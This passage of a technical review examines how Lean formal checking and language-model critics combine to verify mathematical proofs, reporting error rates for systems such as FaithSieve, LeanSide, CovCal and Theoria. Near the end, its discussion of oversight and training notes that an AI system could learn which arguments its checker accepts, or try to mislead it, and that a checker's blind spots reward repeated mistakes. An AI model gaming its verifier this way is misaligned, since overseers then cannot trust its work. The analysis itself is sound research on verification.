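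The comparison therefore reduced both kinds of error, probably because many of the statements it rejected were both unfaithful and unprovable. But the test could not detect an unfaithful statement that still contained the right answer.

A model that compares statements can also miss many unfaithful ones. Two experts reviewed 135 Lean statements from *FaithSieve* and judged 115 faithful and 20 unfaithful. The paper's comparison step had accepted 105 of the faithful statements and 13 of the unfaithful ones. Some of those 13 had extra assumptions, some had weaker conclusions, and others were trivially true.

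When Lean rejects an attempt, Leang and colleagues use a model to judge whether the error is in the mathematics or the Lean code. In one of their examples, the system had derived π⁷ instead of π⁶, so it had to redo the mathematics rather than the Lean code.

### LeanSide's verdicts on student proofs

Researchers at Berkeley built *LeanSide* and tried it in an advanced undergraduate linear algebra course. It turns each step of a student's proof into a separate Lean lemma and tries to prove it. The student sees a verdict on each step beside a plain-language version of the lemma, which they can compare with what they wrote.

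In sessions with 23 students, the system checked 137 proofs. Experts judged 56 of them correct, 57 wrong, and 24 incomplete but otherwise correct. The system marked 11 of the 56 correct proofs as wrong and 4 as incomplete, a false rejection rate of 27%. It very rarely accepted a proof that was wrong or incomplete.

The experts also judged the individual steps, apart from four that were too ambiguous:

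| | Right steps | Wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,038 | 117 |
| Translated unfaithfully | 18 | 22 |
| Translated faithfully | 1,020 | 95 |
| Faithful, but wrong verdict | 40 rejected | 1 accepted |

The system rejected only 4% of the correct steps that it had translated faithfully, but a proof fails if any of its steps fails. The proofs averaged about eight steps. If each step had an independent 4% chance of being falsely rejected, about 28% of correct eight-step proofs would fail. The system actually marked 20% of correct proofs as wrong, perhaps because the rejected steps tended to occur in the same proofs.

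Some correct steps failed because the prover couldn't find a proof. To keep the system fast, the researchers used quick models and gave them a library of lemmas for the expected solutions, so a student with an unusual strategy might need a lemma that the library lacked. Other correct steps failed because students left out details that a human reader would fill in. For example, a student might write P = UΣV without saying that the letters stand for matrices, and the system might then treat them as real numbers.

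The one wrong step that passed never reached the kernel because the system had misclassified it as a repetition of a known fact, and the system does not check such repetitions.

The low rate of one false acceptance among 95 wrong steps excludes another 22 wrong steps that the system translated unfaithfully. In 12 of these, the system corrected a small slip, such as a missing transpose that made two matrices' dimensions incompatible. Lean cannot compile a product of such matrices, so the system kept revising the statement until it compiled, which removed the student's error. If all 22 steps passed in their altered form, the false acceptance rate for steps was 23 out of 117, or 20%.

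The students provided some protection against this. They agreed with the experts on 83% of the unfaithful steps, and in 11 revisions a student found a mistake by noticing that the system's version differed from their own. But they tended to look first at steps with error messages and sometimes missed an altered step that the system had marked as correct.

### When does a Lean proof support an answer?

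*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler use of Lean, choosing among an AI model's final answers. The study used 378 short-answer problems from MATH-500, a collection of competition problems. A model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and the system grouped them by final answer. A second model wrote Lean statements for the four most common answers, and Lean tried to prove them with a fixed set of tactics.

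Suppose that 20 of the 32 solutions give the answer 1/2, 8 give 3/4 and 4 give 1. The Lean statements for 1/2 and 3/4 compile, but Lean proves only the one for 3/4. The researchers describe such a result with three measures:

- Typed coverage is the share of solutions whose answer has a Lean statement that compiles. Here it is 28/32, or 87.5%.
- Proved coverage is the share of solutions whose answer has a Lean proof. Here it is 8/32, or 25%.
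- The formal margin is the share for the most common proved answer minus the share for its most common unproved rival. Here it is 25 − 62.5, or −37.5 percentage points.

A negative margin is a warning sign. Lean has proved something about 3/4, but most solutions give another answer, which Lean has neither proved nor disproved. Whether the proved answer was right depended strongly on proved coverage:

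| Proved coverage | Problems | Problems with a Lean proof | Most common proved answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | 283 | 10 | 20% |
| 25% to 50% | 6 | 6 | 33% |
| 50% to 75% | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 75% or more | 85 | 85 | 96% |

Similarly, the proved answer was right for 98% of problems with a margin of at least 50 points and for 10% of those with a negative margin.

These contrasts are limited evidence. The 20% comes from only ten problems, two of which had the right answer. High proved coverage also means that most of the 32 solutions agree, and agreement is itself evidence that an answer is right. Choosing the most common answer, without Lean, gave the right answer 91% of the time. A rule that accepted an answer only when enough solutions agreed covered 89% of the problems and was right on 97% of those. Lean's proofs covered 28% of the problems, and the proved answer was right on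 about 86% of those.

Many of the Lean proofs had little to do with the problem. For one problem with the answer 129, the model's statement amounted to this:

```lean
theorem answer : ∃ n : ℕ, n > 125 ∧ n = 129 := by
  exact ⟨129, by norm_num, rfl⟩
```

The theorem is that some number is greater than 125 and equal to 129. It leaves out the condition that makes 129 the answer, so the same proof would work for 130.

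An automatic check classified 23% of the 314 proved statements as identities such as 129 = 129, and 74% as true and nontrivial. One person then examined 45 examples, including some that Lean had not proved. All six arithmetic statements in this audit were faithful to their problems, but none of the six that asserted existence, divisibility or similar properties were. The researchers estimate from these results that about 43% of all the proved statements were faithful. An irrelevant statement is as easy to prove for a wrong answer as for a right one, so much of the 86% probably reflects the quality of the original solutions.

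Most failures happened before Lean attempted a proof. Of 1,403 candidate answers, 53% never got a usable Lean statement and 18% got a statement that did not compile. Another 19% had a statement that compiled but that the tactics could not prove, and Lean proved the remaining 10%. Treating every unproved answer as wrong would therefore mostly have rejected answers because their translation into Lean had failed. Average proved coverage fell from 44% on the easiest problems to 16% on the hardest.

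A better formalizer made a large difference. When the researchers replaced the general coding model with Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, a model of similar size trained for Lean proofs, Lean proved at least one answer for 79% of the problems, and the proved answers were still right 86% of the time. With a 32-billion-parameter version, Lean proved at least one answer for only 64% of the problems. The larger model's statements compiled about as often, but the fixed tactics proved fewer of them. Bourigault and colleagues don't report how many of the new statements were faithful. That matters because *FaithformBench* found the most silent corrections in a formalizer from the same Goedel project.

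### Accepting only what the evidence supports

Bourigault and colleagues also propose CovCal, a method for limiting the risk of false acceptance. It accepts a proved answer only if typed coverage, proved coverage and the margin all exceed chosen thresholds, and otherwise abstains. It sets the thresholds using problems with known answers, and it accepts nothing unless it can show, with 95% confidence, that at most 15% of accepted answers will be wrong.

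If the true error rate were 15%, the probability of seeing no errors in m accepted answers would be 0.85ᵐ. This first falls below 5% at m = 19, so 19 accepted answers without an error are enough to support the claim that the true rate is below 15%. But the researchers consider 125 combinations of thresholds, and one of them might look good by luck. Their stricter version corrects for this by dividing the 5% by 125, which raises the requirement to 49 accepted answers without an error.

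With the original formalizer, only about 42 of the 151 problems set aside for this test had a Lean proof. That was usually too few for the strict version to succeed even with no errors, and it abstained on every problem in all 20 random splits of the data. A less demanding version, which chooses the thresholds on separate problems and then tests only that choice, succeeded in 12 of the 20 splits. In those 12, it accepted about 21% of problems and was right on 93% of them. With Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, the strict version succeeded in 17 splits and the less demanding one in all 20. Each accepted about 48% of problems and was right on 98% of them.

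The guarantee applies to the average error rate on similar problems, not to any particular answer, and it no longer holds if the problems change. The experiment also used small, older models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and evaluated final answers instead of proofs, so its coverage and faithfulness figures are poor estimates for current systems.

### Both methods on the same proofs

The closest available comparison comes from Wang and colleagues, who had GPT-5.4 judge 550 proofs written by GPT-4o. They used the model once as a plain critic and once inside *FaithSieve*, which tries to confirm or refute doubtful steps in Lean. Experts had labeled every proof. In the terms used here, the results were:

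| Proofs | Method | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad | Critic alone | 8 of 197 (4.1%) | 33 of 153 (21.6%) |
| Olympiad | Critic with Lean | 8 of 197 (4.1%) | 14 of 153 (9.2%) |
| University | Critic alone | 4 of 70 (5.7%) | 22 of 130 (16.9%) |
| University | Critic with Lean | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 9 of 130 (6.9%) |

In this case, adding formal checking mainly reduced the number of correct proofs rejected, although it is usually added to catch wrong ones. The critic alone may have flagged steps because they looked suspicious, and closer checking then showed that many of them were valid.

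The plain critic was handicapped, though, because it could reply with only a verdict or a step number. Taking five such readings, or adding a second critic and an adjudicator, did not improve its verdicts on the university proofs. *FaithSieve* also used about 137 times as many tokens per problem as a single reading.

*FaithSieve* treats a failed Lean proof as no evidence either way and uses a language model to weigh the results, so this is not a test of a purely formal pipeline. A pipeline that rejected everything it could not prove would have a much higher false rejection rate, as *LeanSide* does.

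The critic's low false acceptance rates also depend on which proofs it checks, since GPT-5.2 Pro accepted 38% of the wrong proofs in *QEDBENCH*. Small differences between such rates mean little because human graders also disagree. Ospanov and colleagues cite an agreement rate of about 90.4% for mathematics competitions where graders mark each solution as either right or wrong.

### What acceptance tells you

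As the share of correct proofs among those submitted falls, a critic's acceptances become less reliable faster than a formal pipeline's. In this example, with rates invented to reflect each method's strengths, a formal pipeline and a critic each check 1,000 proofs. The pipeline accepts 55% of correct proofs and 1% of wrong ones, while the critic accepts 92% of correct proofs and 12% of wrong ones.

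| Right proofs among 1,000 | Method | Right accepted | Wrong accepted | Accepted proofs that are right | Rejected proofs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | Formal pipeline | 330 | 4 | 98.8% | 40.5% |
| 600 | Critic | 552 | 48 | 92.0% | 12.0% |
| 50 | Formal pipeline | 27.5 | 9.5 | 74.3% | 2.3% |
| 50 | Critic | 46 | 114 | 28.8% | 0.5% |

When most proofs are correct, both methods seem reliable, and the critic accepts 222 more of the correct proofs than the formal pipeline does. When only 50 are correct, most of the proofs the critic accepts are wrong, as are a quarter of those the formal pipeline accepts. Claimed solutions to famous open problems may well resemble the case where few proofs are correct.

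A quick way to do this calculation is to multiply the initial odds that a proof is right by the ratio of the method's acceptance rate for right proofs to its acceptance rate for wrong ones. The ratio is 55 for the formal pipeline and about 7.7 for the critic. With 600 right proofs and 400 wrong ones, the initial odds are 1.5 to 1. Acceptance by the formal pipeline raises them to 82.5 to 1, and acceptance by the critic raises them to 11.5 to 1.

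A rejection by the critic divides the odds that a proof is right by 11, while a rejection by the formal pipeline divides them by only about 2.2, because the pipeline also rejects 45% of right proofs. Someone who has both verdicts should therefore give more weight to the pipeline's acceptances and the critic's rejections.

### Which error matters more?

In refereeing, a false acceptance is usually worse, because other mathematicians may build on a wrong theorem for years. A false rejection does less harm if a person reads the objection before the journal decides, since the author can answer it. But an editor should not treat a failed formalization as an objection, because in the example with 600 right proofs, two-fifths of the proofs that the formal pipeline rejects are right.

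An editor who uses several critics can adjust the balance between accepting wrong proofs and rejecting right ones. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that requiring all critics to agree made a pass more trustworthy, while a majority vote recognized more of the right proofs. Neither rule was better overall, although the researchers had predicted that unanimity would be. Unanimity suits a final decision, while a majority vote suits early screening, which should not reject good work.

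False acceptances are particularly harmful in training, where a model learns from the proofs that a checker rewards. If the checker repeatedly misses the same kind of mistake, the model can learn to make it. Repeated attempts also raise the chance that the checker accepts a wrong proof. Suppose a model makes ten wrong attempts at a theorem and the checker's errors are independent. A critic that accepts 12% of wrong proofs will accept at least one with probability 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or about 72%. For a formal pipeline that accepts 1%, the probability is about 10%.

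Rewarding a repaired proof is appropriate if the model is learning to write Lean proofs, but if it is learning to write proofs in words, the reward reinforces the mistake in the text. False rejections can also do harm by teaching a model to avoid subjects that are hard to formalize. Bourigault and colleagues warn that treating failed verification as proof of error can produce misleading training signals.

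The measured error rates may be too optimistic for oversight, where people must decide whether they can rely on an AI system's work. Researchers mostly measure these rates on ordinary proofs, whose authors were not trying to fool the checker. Wrong proofs may pass far more often if they come from a system that has learned which arguments its critic accepts, or that is trying to mislead it. Persuasive writing does not affect Lean's kernel, but it may affect the models that translate the proof and compare the statements. A low false acceptance rate under deliberate attack is therefore the most important property for oversight, and people can review what the checker rejects. That review also takes work, because if 600 of 1,000 proofs are right, people would have to examine 666 proofs with the formal pipeline in the example and 400 with the critic.

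## Can one formalize only the steps in doubt?

A pipeline that sends every step to Lean fails to verify many correct proofs, because one unconfirmed step is enough to fail the whole proof. But most steps in a typical proof are not in doubt, so a critic can read the proof first and send Lean only the inferences that look suspicious.

Mathematicians have made this kind of choice by hand. Peter Scholze spent much of 2019 on the proof of a theorem about liquid real vector spaces. Other arguments would rely on the theorem without rechecking its proof, and Scholze suspected that nobody else had dared to read the details. In December 2020 he challenged Lean users to check the proof, adding, as Quanta Magazine (2021) reports, "Better be sure it's correct". Scholze already knew where his doubts lay, but in an automatic system a language model has to identify the doubtful steps in each proof.

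### The right step, and the right claim about it

FaithSieve, a system by Wang and colleagues (August 2026), is the most developed version of this idea. They say a formal check must concern the same local step as the written proof, a condition they call locality, and its Lean statement must be faithful to what that step claims.

A short proof shows why locality matters:

> Let x be a real number greater than 2. Then x² > 5. Hence x² > 4.

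The middle claim is wrong, since 2.1² = 4.41. But the conclusion follows directly from the assumption, and Lean accepts this:

```lean
theorem jump (x : ℝ) (hx : 2 < x) : 4 < x^2 := by
  nlinarith
```

The prover has proved the theorem without using the faulty step. Comparing the Lean statement with the theorem would not reveal the error, because the two match exactly. To test the step, one has to state it separately in Lean as the claim that x > 2 implies x² > 5, which has no proof. Stronger provers can skip more of an argument, so checking steps individually becomes more important as provers improve.

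Stating the doubtful step as its own theorem should also make a model less likely to silently correct it during translation. When Gui and colleagues altered a number or symbol inside a proof, the five models they tested that were not built to translate proofs kept the change in only 6.3% of classifiable outputs. All seven models kept changes more often when they were in the theorem's statement. On one problem collection, ProofBridge, a model trained to translate proofs, kept 39% of altered numbers in proofs and 79% in statements. Gemini 3.1 Pro restored the original in most cases even when the change was in the statement.

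Selective formalization also sends Lean the steps that translators handle worst. In the Berkeley classroom trial, *LeanSide* mistranslated incorrect steps about ten times as often as correct ones.

### Earlier ways of dividing a proof

*Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (Jiang, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) uses written proofs to help an automated prover find formal ones. A person or a language model drafts a proof in words. A separate language model turns the draft into an Isabelle sketch, which states the main steps as formal claims but leaves out their proofs. The prover then tries to supply those proofs. On 244 competition problems, the prover solved 20.9% by itself and 39.3% with sketches based on human proofs.

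The researchers also examined 50 AI-written drafts that had led to accepted formal proofs and found that 21 were wrong. In 13 of these cases, the system had mostly ignored the draft and the prover had found its own proof, which is a failure of locality. In the other eight, the translator had corrected or omitted the mistake, which is a failure of faithfulness.

Among the 27 drafts for problems that the prover could not solve without a sketch, 21 (78%) were right, compared with 58% of all the drafts. An accepted formal proof is therefore better evidence for the written argument when the prover needed that argument to succeed.

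Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, moved from finding proofs to checking solutions. Their system considers every step of an AI-written solution and writes a Lean theorem for it. If a step transforms an inequality, for example, the old inequality becomes the hypothesis and the new one the conclusion. Each step ends in one of four states:

- It needs no check, for instance because it only repeats something.
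- The system could not formalize it.
- Lean accepted a proof of it.
- The system formalized it but found no proof.

Safe feeds the sequence of states into a small neural network that estimates whether the solution is right, and combines this estimate with the score from an ordinary model that grades steps in natural language. It does not reject a solution for containing an unproved step, because that step may still be right.

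Safe improved accuracy modestly. On 500 competition problems, the model Llama 3.1 answered 49.1% correctly with one attempt. When the step-grading model chose the best of five attempts, accuracy was 58.1%, and Safe raised it to 60.0%. Checking each step formally took roughly four to eight times as many model calls as grading it in words.

Checking fewer steps saves money. *HERMES* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2025) lets the model solving a problem choose which steps are critical enough to send to Lean. The system tries to prove each claim and its negation in parallel, and it can use proved claims as hypotheses in later checks. With it, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 21 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, up from 15. Because the model selects the steps to check, it may still leave out steps whose errors it has not detected.

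### How FaithSieve checks a proof

FaithSieve examines a finished proof and reports the first wrong step, or that there is none. This small example can follow it through the stages:

> Let x be a positive real number with x² = 4. Then x = 2, and so x³ + x = 10.

A language model first splits each written step into smaller ones. Its instructions forbid it to fix anything, so it must keep wrong equations and decisive words such as "only" and "unique".

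The model then arranges the proof as a tree of proof states. Each state lists the current assumptions and goal. Here the proof starts with the assumptions x > 0 and x² = 4 and the goal x³ + x = 10. The first transition adds x = 2, and the second reaches the goal. A proof by cases would branch, with one state for each case.

Next, the model gives every transition a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The system starts from the earliest transition that scores above 0.6 and also examines up to six transitions before it, because a mistake may become noticeable only in the steps that follow from it. The olympiad proofs in the study had about 16 transitions each, and the system selected 31.5% of the transitions for closer checking.

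For each selected transition, the system writes an obligation, a statement of what must be true for the transition to be valid. A new fact must follow from the earlier assumptions, a list of cases must cover every possibility, and a new goal must be enough to establish the old one. If a transition both adds a fact and changes the goal, the system checks the fact separately so that the proof can't use it before it is justified. In the example, the first obligation is that x > 0 and x² = 4 imply x = 2.

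Pure arithmetic, such as 3 + 4 = 7, goes to a calculation program. For other obligations, a model writes a Lean statement and repairs it until it compiles. Suppose it produces this:

```lean
theorem step (x : ℝ) (h : x^2 = 4) : x = 2 := by
  sorry
```

The condition x > 0 has disappeared, and the statement is false because x could be −2. If the system went on to refute it, it would blame the written proof for an error made in translation. So before it looks for a proof, it calculates a faithfulness score:

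S = √(S_prem · S_conc) · S_hol

A language model rates how well the Lean statement preserves each premise and each part of the conclusion, from 0 for missing or contradicted to 1 for exact. S_prem and S_conc are the averages of these ratings. S_hol is the average of five broader ratings, which cover whether the statement

- concerns the same transition,
- keeps the same objects,
- keeps the direction of the implication,
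- keeps assumptions and conclusions in their roles, and
- has real mathematical content.

In the example, one of the two premises survives, so S_prem = (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. The conclusion is intact, so S_conc = 1. If S_hol is 0.8, then S = √0.5 · 0.8, or about 0.57. If both premises had disappeared, S would be 0, no matter how accurate the conclusion was.

The formula can miss added premises. S_prem averages over the original's premises, so a Lean statement that keeps them all and adds another still gets a full S_prem score, and only S_hol can reflect the addition. When experts reviewed the system's translations, 5 of the 13 unfaithful statements that passed had added or strengthened assumptions.

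A statement that scores too low goes back to the model with a description of what changed. The direction of the implication, the roles and the conclusion must also each pass separately, because otherwise a proof of the converse could pass on a good average score.

Once a statement passes, a model has ten minutes to find a Lean proof. If the step looks right, the model tries to prove the claim, and if it looks wrong, the model tries to prove the negation or find a counterexample. A valid step that looks wrong may remain undecided, because its negation has no proof. Hermes avoids this by trying to prove both the claim and its negation.

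Finally, the system traces the results back to the original steps and reports the earliest step with reliable evidence against it. If there is no such step, a language model weighs all the evidence collected and either names a risky step or calls the proof correct. In that case the model judges the whole proof, even if Lean has confirmed several steps.

### Two mistakes that Lean confirmed

One of the proofs concerned the smallest number of squares of polynomials that add up to X² + 7. It contained the claim that four are enough, because the squares of X² + 2, −1, −1 and −1 add up to X² + 7. At X = 1, X² + 7 equals 8, but the squares add up to 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12. FaithSieve kept all four polynomials in its translation of the claim, and Lean accepted a proof of the translation's negation.

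Another proof derived two equations for the coefficients of a quadratic and concluded that a = 4/3. Without the surrounding assumptions, the refutation amounts to this:

```lean
theorem not_four_thirds (a b : ℝ)
    (h₁ : 12 * a - 2 * b = 20) (h₂ : 9 * a + b = 14) :
    a ≠ 4 / 3 := by
  intro h
  linarith
```

Wang and colleagues explain in words that adding twice the second equation to the first gives 30a = 24, and hence a = 4/5. This is also wrong, because the sum is 30a = 48, which gives a = 8/5. The Lean theorem states only that a is not 4/3, which is true, so checking it could not reveal the error in the explanation.

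### Does it find the first error more often?

Wang and colleagues tested FaithSieve on GPT-4o proofs for 350 olympiad problems in algebra and number theory and 200 university textbook problems. Experts either labeled each proof correct or marked its first wrong step. The table shows how often a plain critic, reading each proof once, and FaithSieve matched the experts' answer exactly.

| Proofs | Model | Single reading | FaithSieve |
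|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad | GPT-5.4 | 72.29% | 81.43% |
| Olympiad | Qwen3.5-9B | 53.71% | 74.00% |
| University | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | 84.5% |
| University | Qwen3.5-9B | 61.0% | 69.5% |

With FaithSieve, the small open model Qwen3.5-9B did slightly better on the olympiad proofs than GPT-5.4 did with a single reading.

Much of GPT-5.4's improvement came from accepting correct proofs that a single reading had flagged. It improved less at locating first errors, going from 133 to 146 of the 197 incorrect olympiad proofs and from 42 to 48 of the 70 incorrect university proofs.

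Results varied by field. FaithSieve with GPT-5.4 was right on all 40 linear algebra proofs but only 18 of 30 in convex analysis. In convex optimization, it did no better than a single reading. The last two fields had too few proofs for firm conclusions.

To find out which parts mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time and repeated the olympiad test, reusing saved results from earlier stages where they could.

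| Version | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 81.4% | 74.0% |
| Without Lean or arithmetic checks | 73.4% | 71.1% |
| With the faithfulness filter off or loosened | 70.9% | 70.9% |
| With the original steps instead of small transitions | 60.9% | 62.3% |
| Single reading | 72.3% | 53.7% |

Formal and arithmetic checks added eight points for GPT-5.4 but only three for Qwen3.5-9B, where most of the improvement came from looking at one small transition at a time. Locality and the faithfulness filter both matter, especially locality. GPT-5.4 did much worse with the original coarse steps than with a single reading. Loosening the filter made its results slightly worse than using no formal checks, although that difference is only nine proofs. Even the stricter filter lets many unfaithful statements through, so a better one might raise accuracy further.

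### Would more reading do as well?

FaithSieve used about 125,000 tokens per problem with GPT-5.4, far more than a single reading would use. Perhaps a critic given the same number of tokens would do as well without Lean. The researchers tested this with Qwen3.5-9B on 200 worked solutions to exercises in arithmetic, tracking swapped objects, and matching brackets.

FaithSieve found the exact answer 61.0% of the time. A majority vote of 241 separate readings, which used about as many tokens, reached 51.0%, no better than a single reading. On 90 of the 200 problems, all 241 readings agreed, so voting could not change the result. A more elaborate critic, which split up the solution and had models argue for and against each suspected error, reached 55.5% with 83% of the tokens.

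Lean's contribution is therefore hard to replace with repetition, at least for this model. But the researchers turned off the model's thinking mode and limited each of the 241 replies to 64 tokens. A critic that reasons at length before answering would be a tougher comparison. These exercises are also very different from research proofs.

### Errors that nobody suspects

If the critic doesn't flag a step, Lean may never check it. In an audit of 25 wrong olympiad proofs, the search for suspect steps covered the first error in 23. It was less reliable on individual transitions, flagging 174 of the 267 that a human reviewer considered faulty. But the first error matters most, and later faults often follow from it.

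A formal check can't catch an error in a step that wasn't selected, which probably explains why FaithSieve accepted as many wrong olympiad proofs as the plain critic did. The false acceptance rate of selective formalization therefore depends heavily on the critic that selects the steps, even if Lean never makes a mistake.

The error can also disappear before the search begins, when the model splits the proof. Experts compared 50 proofs with their split versions and found that the first error survived in 43. In the other seven, the model failed to preserve it despite its instructions.

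One safeguard would be to formalize a few randomly chosen steps that the critic did not flag. This would rarely catch an error in any particular proof, but over many proofs it would show how often the critic misses errors.

### Steps that stay undecided

Lean often cannot settle even the steps that are sent to it. In a human audit, Ospanov and colleagues judged 86% of Hermes's translations faithful on ordinary competition problems and 80% on the harder AIME problems. The prover found proofs for 87% of the formalized steps on the ordinary problems and 76% on the AIME problems.

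At these rates, the more checks a solution needs, the less likely they are all to succeed. DeepSeek-V3.2 called Hermes about ten times per AIME problem. If each of ten steps had an independent 76% chance of being proved, all ten would be proved only about 6% of the time.

The failures also cluster by subject. Geometry accounted for 30 of 100 steps that the prover could neither prove nor refute, but only 7 of 100 that the system handled successfully. Mathlib has about a tenth as many declarations in geometry as in algebra. In a field with little library support, the prover may therefore be unable to confirm or rule out the errors that the critic suspects.

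A system can at least keep track of which steps remain unverified. *StepProof* (Hu, Grechuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that checks a written proof sentence by sentence in Isabelle. If a sentence fails but the user still believes it, they can put it on hold and continue. The tool highlights that sentence in yellow so readers can see that it has not been verified.

### Valid steps that do not add up

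Even if every step in doubt passes, the proof may fail as a whole. Here is an argument that x² ≥ x for every real number x:

1. If x ≥ 1, multiplying both sides by x gives x² ≥ x.
2. If x ≤ 0, then x² ≥ 0 ≥ x.
3. Hence x² ≥ x in every case.

Lean can confirm steps 1 and 2, but the theorem is false, for instance at x = 1/2. The proof's cases mistakenly leave out the numbers between 0 and 1. FaithSieve has a type of obligation for this problem, but it helps only if the system selects the transition that divides the proof into cases.

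Reusing confirmed steps can cause a similar problem. Suppose a proof shows that x = 2 in the case x > 0, and a system stores that conclusion without the condition. If it later supplies x = 2 as a hypothesis in the case x < 0, the hypotheses contradict each other, and Lean can prove anything from them.

A more thorough remedy is to formalize the proof's skeleton, with every step stated and the individual proofs left as `sorry`. If the final deduction goes through, the theorem follows provided that each step is right. In the example it would not, because neither case covers x = 1/2. Several systems do something like this:

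- The sketches of Jiang and colleagues are skeletons of this kind.
- Hu and colleagues combine all the steps for a final check against the goal.
- *ProofFlow* (2025) first maps which steps depend on which, and then formalizes each as a lemma.

*Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) describes isolating a step by placing `sorry` in every other step, so that Isabelle can check that step even if others are wrong.

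Combining the two would mean formalizing the whole structure of the argument in Lean but only the doubtful proofs. Someone would still have to translate the statement of every step, including those nobody questions, and each translation could change the argument. In a field whose definitions Mathlib lacks, formalizing the structure may be most of the work.

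## How else can formal and informal checking be combined?

When a system formalizes selected steps, one language model chooses what Lean checks and another weighs the results. Other designs use Lean at a different point, or borrow the structure of a formal proof without using Lean. All of them rely on a model's unproved judgment, and what "accepted" means for a proof or answer depends on where the design uses that judgment.

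### Formal structure in ordinary language

Formal proofs are easy to check partly because they consist of self-contained pieces with explicit assumptions. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* describes a system from Stanford that gives proofs this structure while keeping them in ordinary language. A model rewrites the proof as modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and proof. Modules may cite one another, but not circularly, and they can inherit assumptions, such as "let S be a vector space", from the part of the proof they belong to.

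The instructions forbid the model to repair or strengthen the argument, and another check compares the modules with the original. A model then checks each module separately, assuming the modules it cites are correct. Finally, a model called the calibrator reads all the objections, decides which ones count, and traces them to places in the original proof. The system can repeat the whole procedure several times and reject the proof if any run finds an error.

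One of the test proofs, a solution to an Olympiad problem from 2024, contained a mistake that amounts to this:

> **Premise:** S never contains both d and −d, for any nonzero number d.
> **Conclusion:** All nonzero members of S have the same sign.

The set {1, −2} satisfies the premise but not the conclusion. The original solution stated the two in different places. Rewriting it brought them together, and the model then detected that the conclusion does not follow from the premise.

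The researchers also prove that if the modules are short and not deeply nested, the amount of text needed for each check does not grow with the length of the proof. This matters because language models tend to make more mistakes when they read more text.

ArxivMathGradingBench was built to test the method on research mathematics. It contains 100 papers from the preprint server arXiv whose authors later disclosed an error, with 109 known errors in total. In one case, the author commented that someone had pointed out a mistake in the calculations for Lemma 4.1 and that the main results were unchanged. With the small model GPT-5.4 mini and eight runs per paper, the method found more of the known errors than direct reading did and raised fewer other objections. But both methods missed roughly 40% of the known errors.

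Some of the other objections may be valid, since authors disclose only the errors they know about. But the benchmark checks only the location of an error, so a critic gets credit for flagging the right lemma even if its reason is wrong.

A smaller test also required a correct description of each error. It used 16 AI-written proofs of research problems, in which expert referees had found 24 errors. With GPT-5.5, a single run of the method found 66% of the errors, compared with 54% for direct reading. About three-quarters of the objections were valid with either method. Only three of the 16 proofs were correct, so the test provides little evidence about false rejections.

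Dividing the proof into pieces does not explain the whole improvement. On competition proofs, the researchers also had a model judge each original step separately, with the full solution in view. This approach needed about 56 calls per solution to find as many errors as direct reading found in one call. The improvement also depended on the calibrator. Without it, the method did worse than direct reading, presumably because many objections to individual modules were trivial or came from the rewriting.

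### Accounting for every change

In *Theoria*, Saldivar and Slivinski (2026) present a system that rewrites a solution as a sequence of states. Each state lists the results established so far and what remains to be found. Every change from one state to the next must be justified by a citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem. A model then judges whether the justification covers the entire change.

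Suppose one state contains ab = ac and the next contains b = c, with "divide both sides by a" as the justification. The division requires a ≠ 0. If no earlier state contains that condition, the judge should reject the step. A reader of ordinary prose can easily miss such an assumption.

Different judges handle citations, computations and facts from the problem, and another judge compares the initial state with the problem text. One model can override a rejection if every objection is pedantic, and another can respond to a rejection by adding a standard convention as a recorded assumption. Theoria then either certifies the answer or declines to.

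The researchers tested Theoria on 185 expert-level questions, many of them in mathematics. It certified 105 answers, of which 96 matched the answer key, including 68 of the 73 in mathematics. The key may be wrong in some of the nine mismatches. A panel of four AI judges sided with Theoria on two and with the key on one, and could not settle the other six.

Declining an answer is weak evidence against it. The model that solved the problems was right on 58 of the 80 that Theoria declined.

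A much simpler method was just as accurate. The researchers had two models rate their confidence in each answer as a whole and took the 105 highest-rated answers from each. For one model, 97 of these were right, and for the other, 98. At least one of the three methods was wrong on 15 problems, but all three were wrong on only two of those. When the researchers kept only the answers that at least two methods had accepted, 102 of 109 were right.

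Theoria's format had a clearer advantage on 95 proofs with one deliberately planted error each. GPT-5.5 judged them both step by step, in Theoria's format, and as a whole:

| Planted error | Proofs | Caught step by step | Caught as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden assumption | 32 | 29 | 20 |
| Invented citation | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Arithmetic error | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Misapplied theorem | 14 | 13 | 13 |
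| Circular reasoning | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Of the 11 additional errors that the step-by-step format caught, nine were hidden assumptions and two were invented citations. Saldivar and Slivinski had predicted that the format would help catch these two types of error, but not arithmetic errors or misapplied theorems. Recording every change exposes an unstated assumption, but a wrong number is visible in either format.

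Some errors don't show up as a suspicious change. The initial state might say "at least" where the problem says "at most", or a word's meaning might shift gradually over several steps. Theoria also relies on language models for every decision for now, though a program could check its computations and Lean could check some of its other steps.

### Training a critic on Lean's verdicts

Lean can also help train a critic that later works without it. For *LeanPRM*, a model wrote each step of a proof in words and again in Lean. The researchers withheld Lean's feedback so that the model wouldn't correct the mistakes they wanted to collect. Lean checked the steps in order, and the researchers labeled every step before the first failure as correct, and the failing step and everything after it as incorrect.

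The resulting collection has 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labeled steps. The critic learns from the written steps and their labels, without any Lean code.

A sound step can fail in Lean because of a technical mistake in the code, so a second model sorted the failures into six mathematical classes, such as unjustified assumptions, and four formal ones, such as applying an equation in the wrong direction. To test the sorting, the researchers had Claude Opus 5 judge 30 failing steps from each of six classes without seeing the labels.

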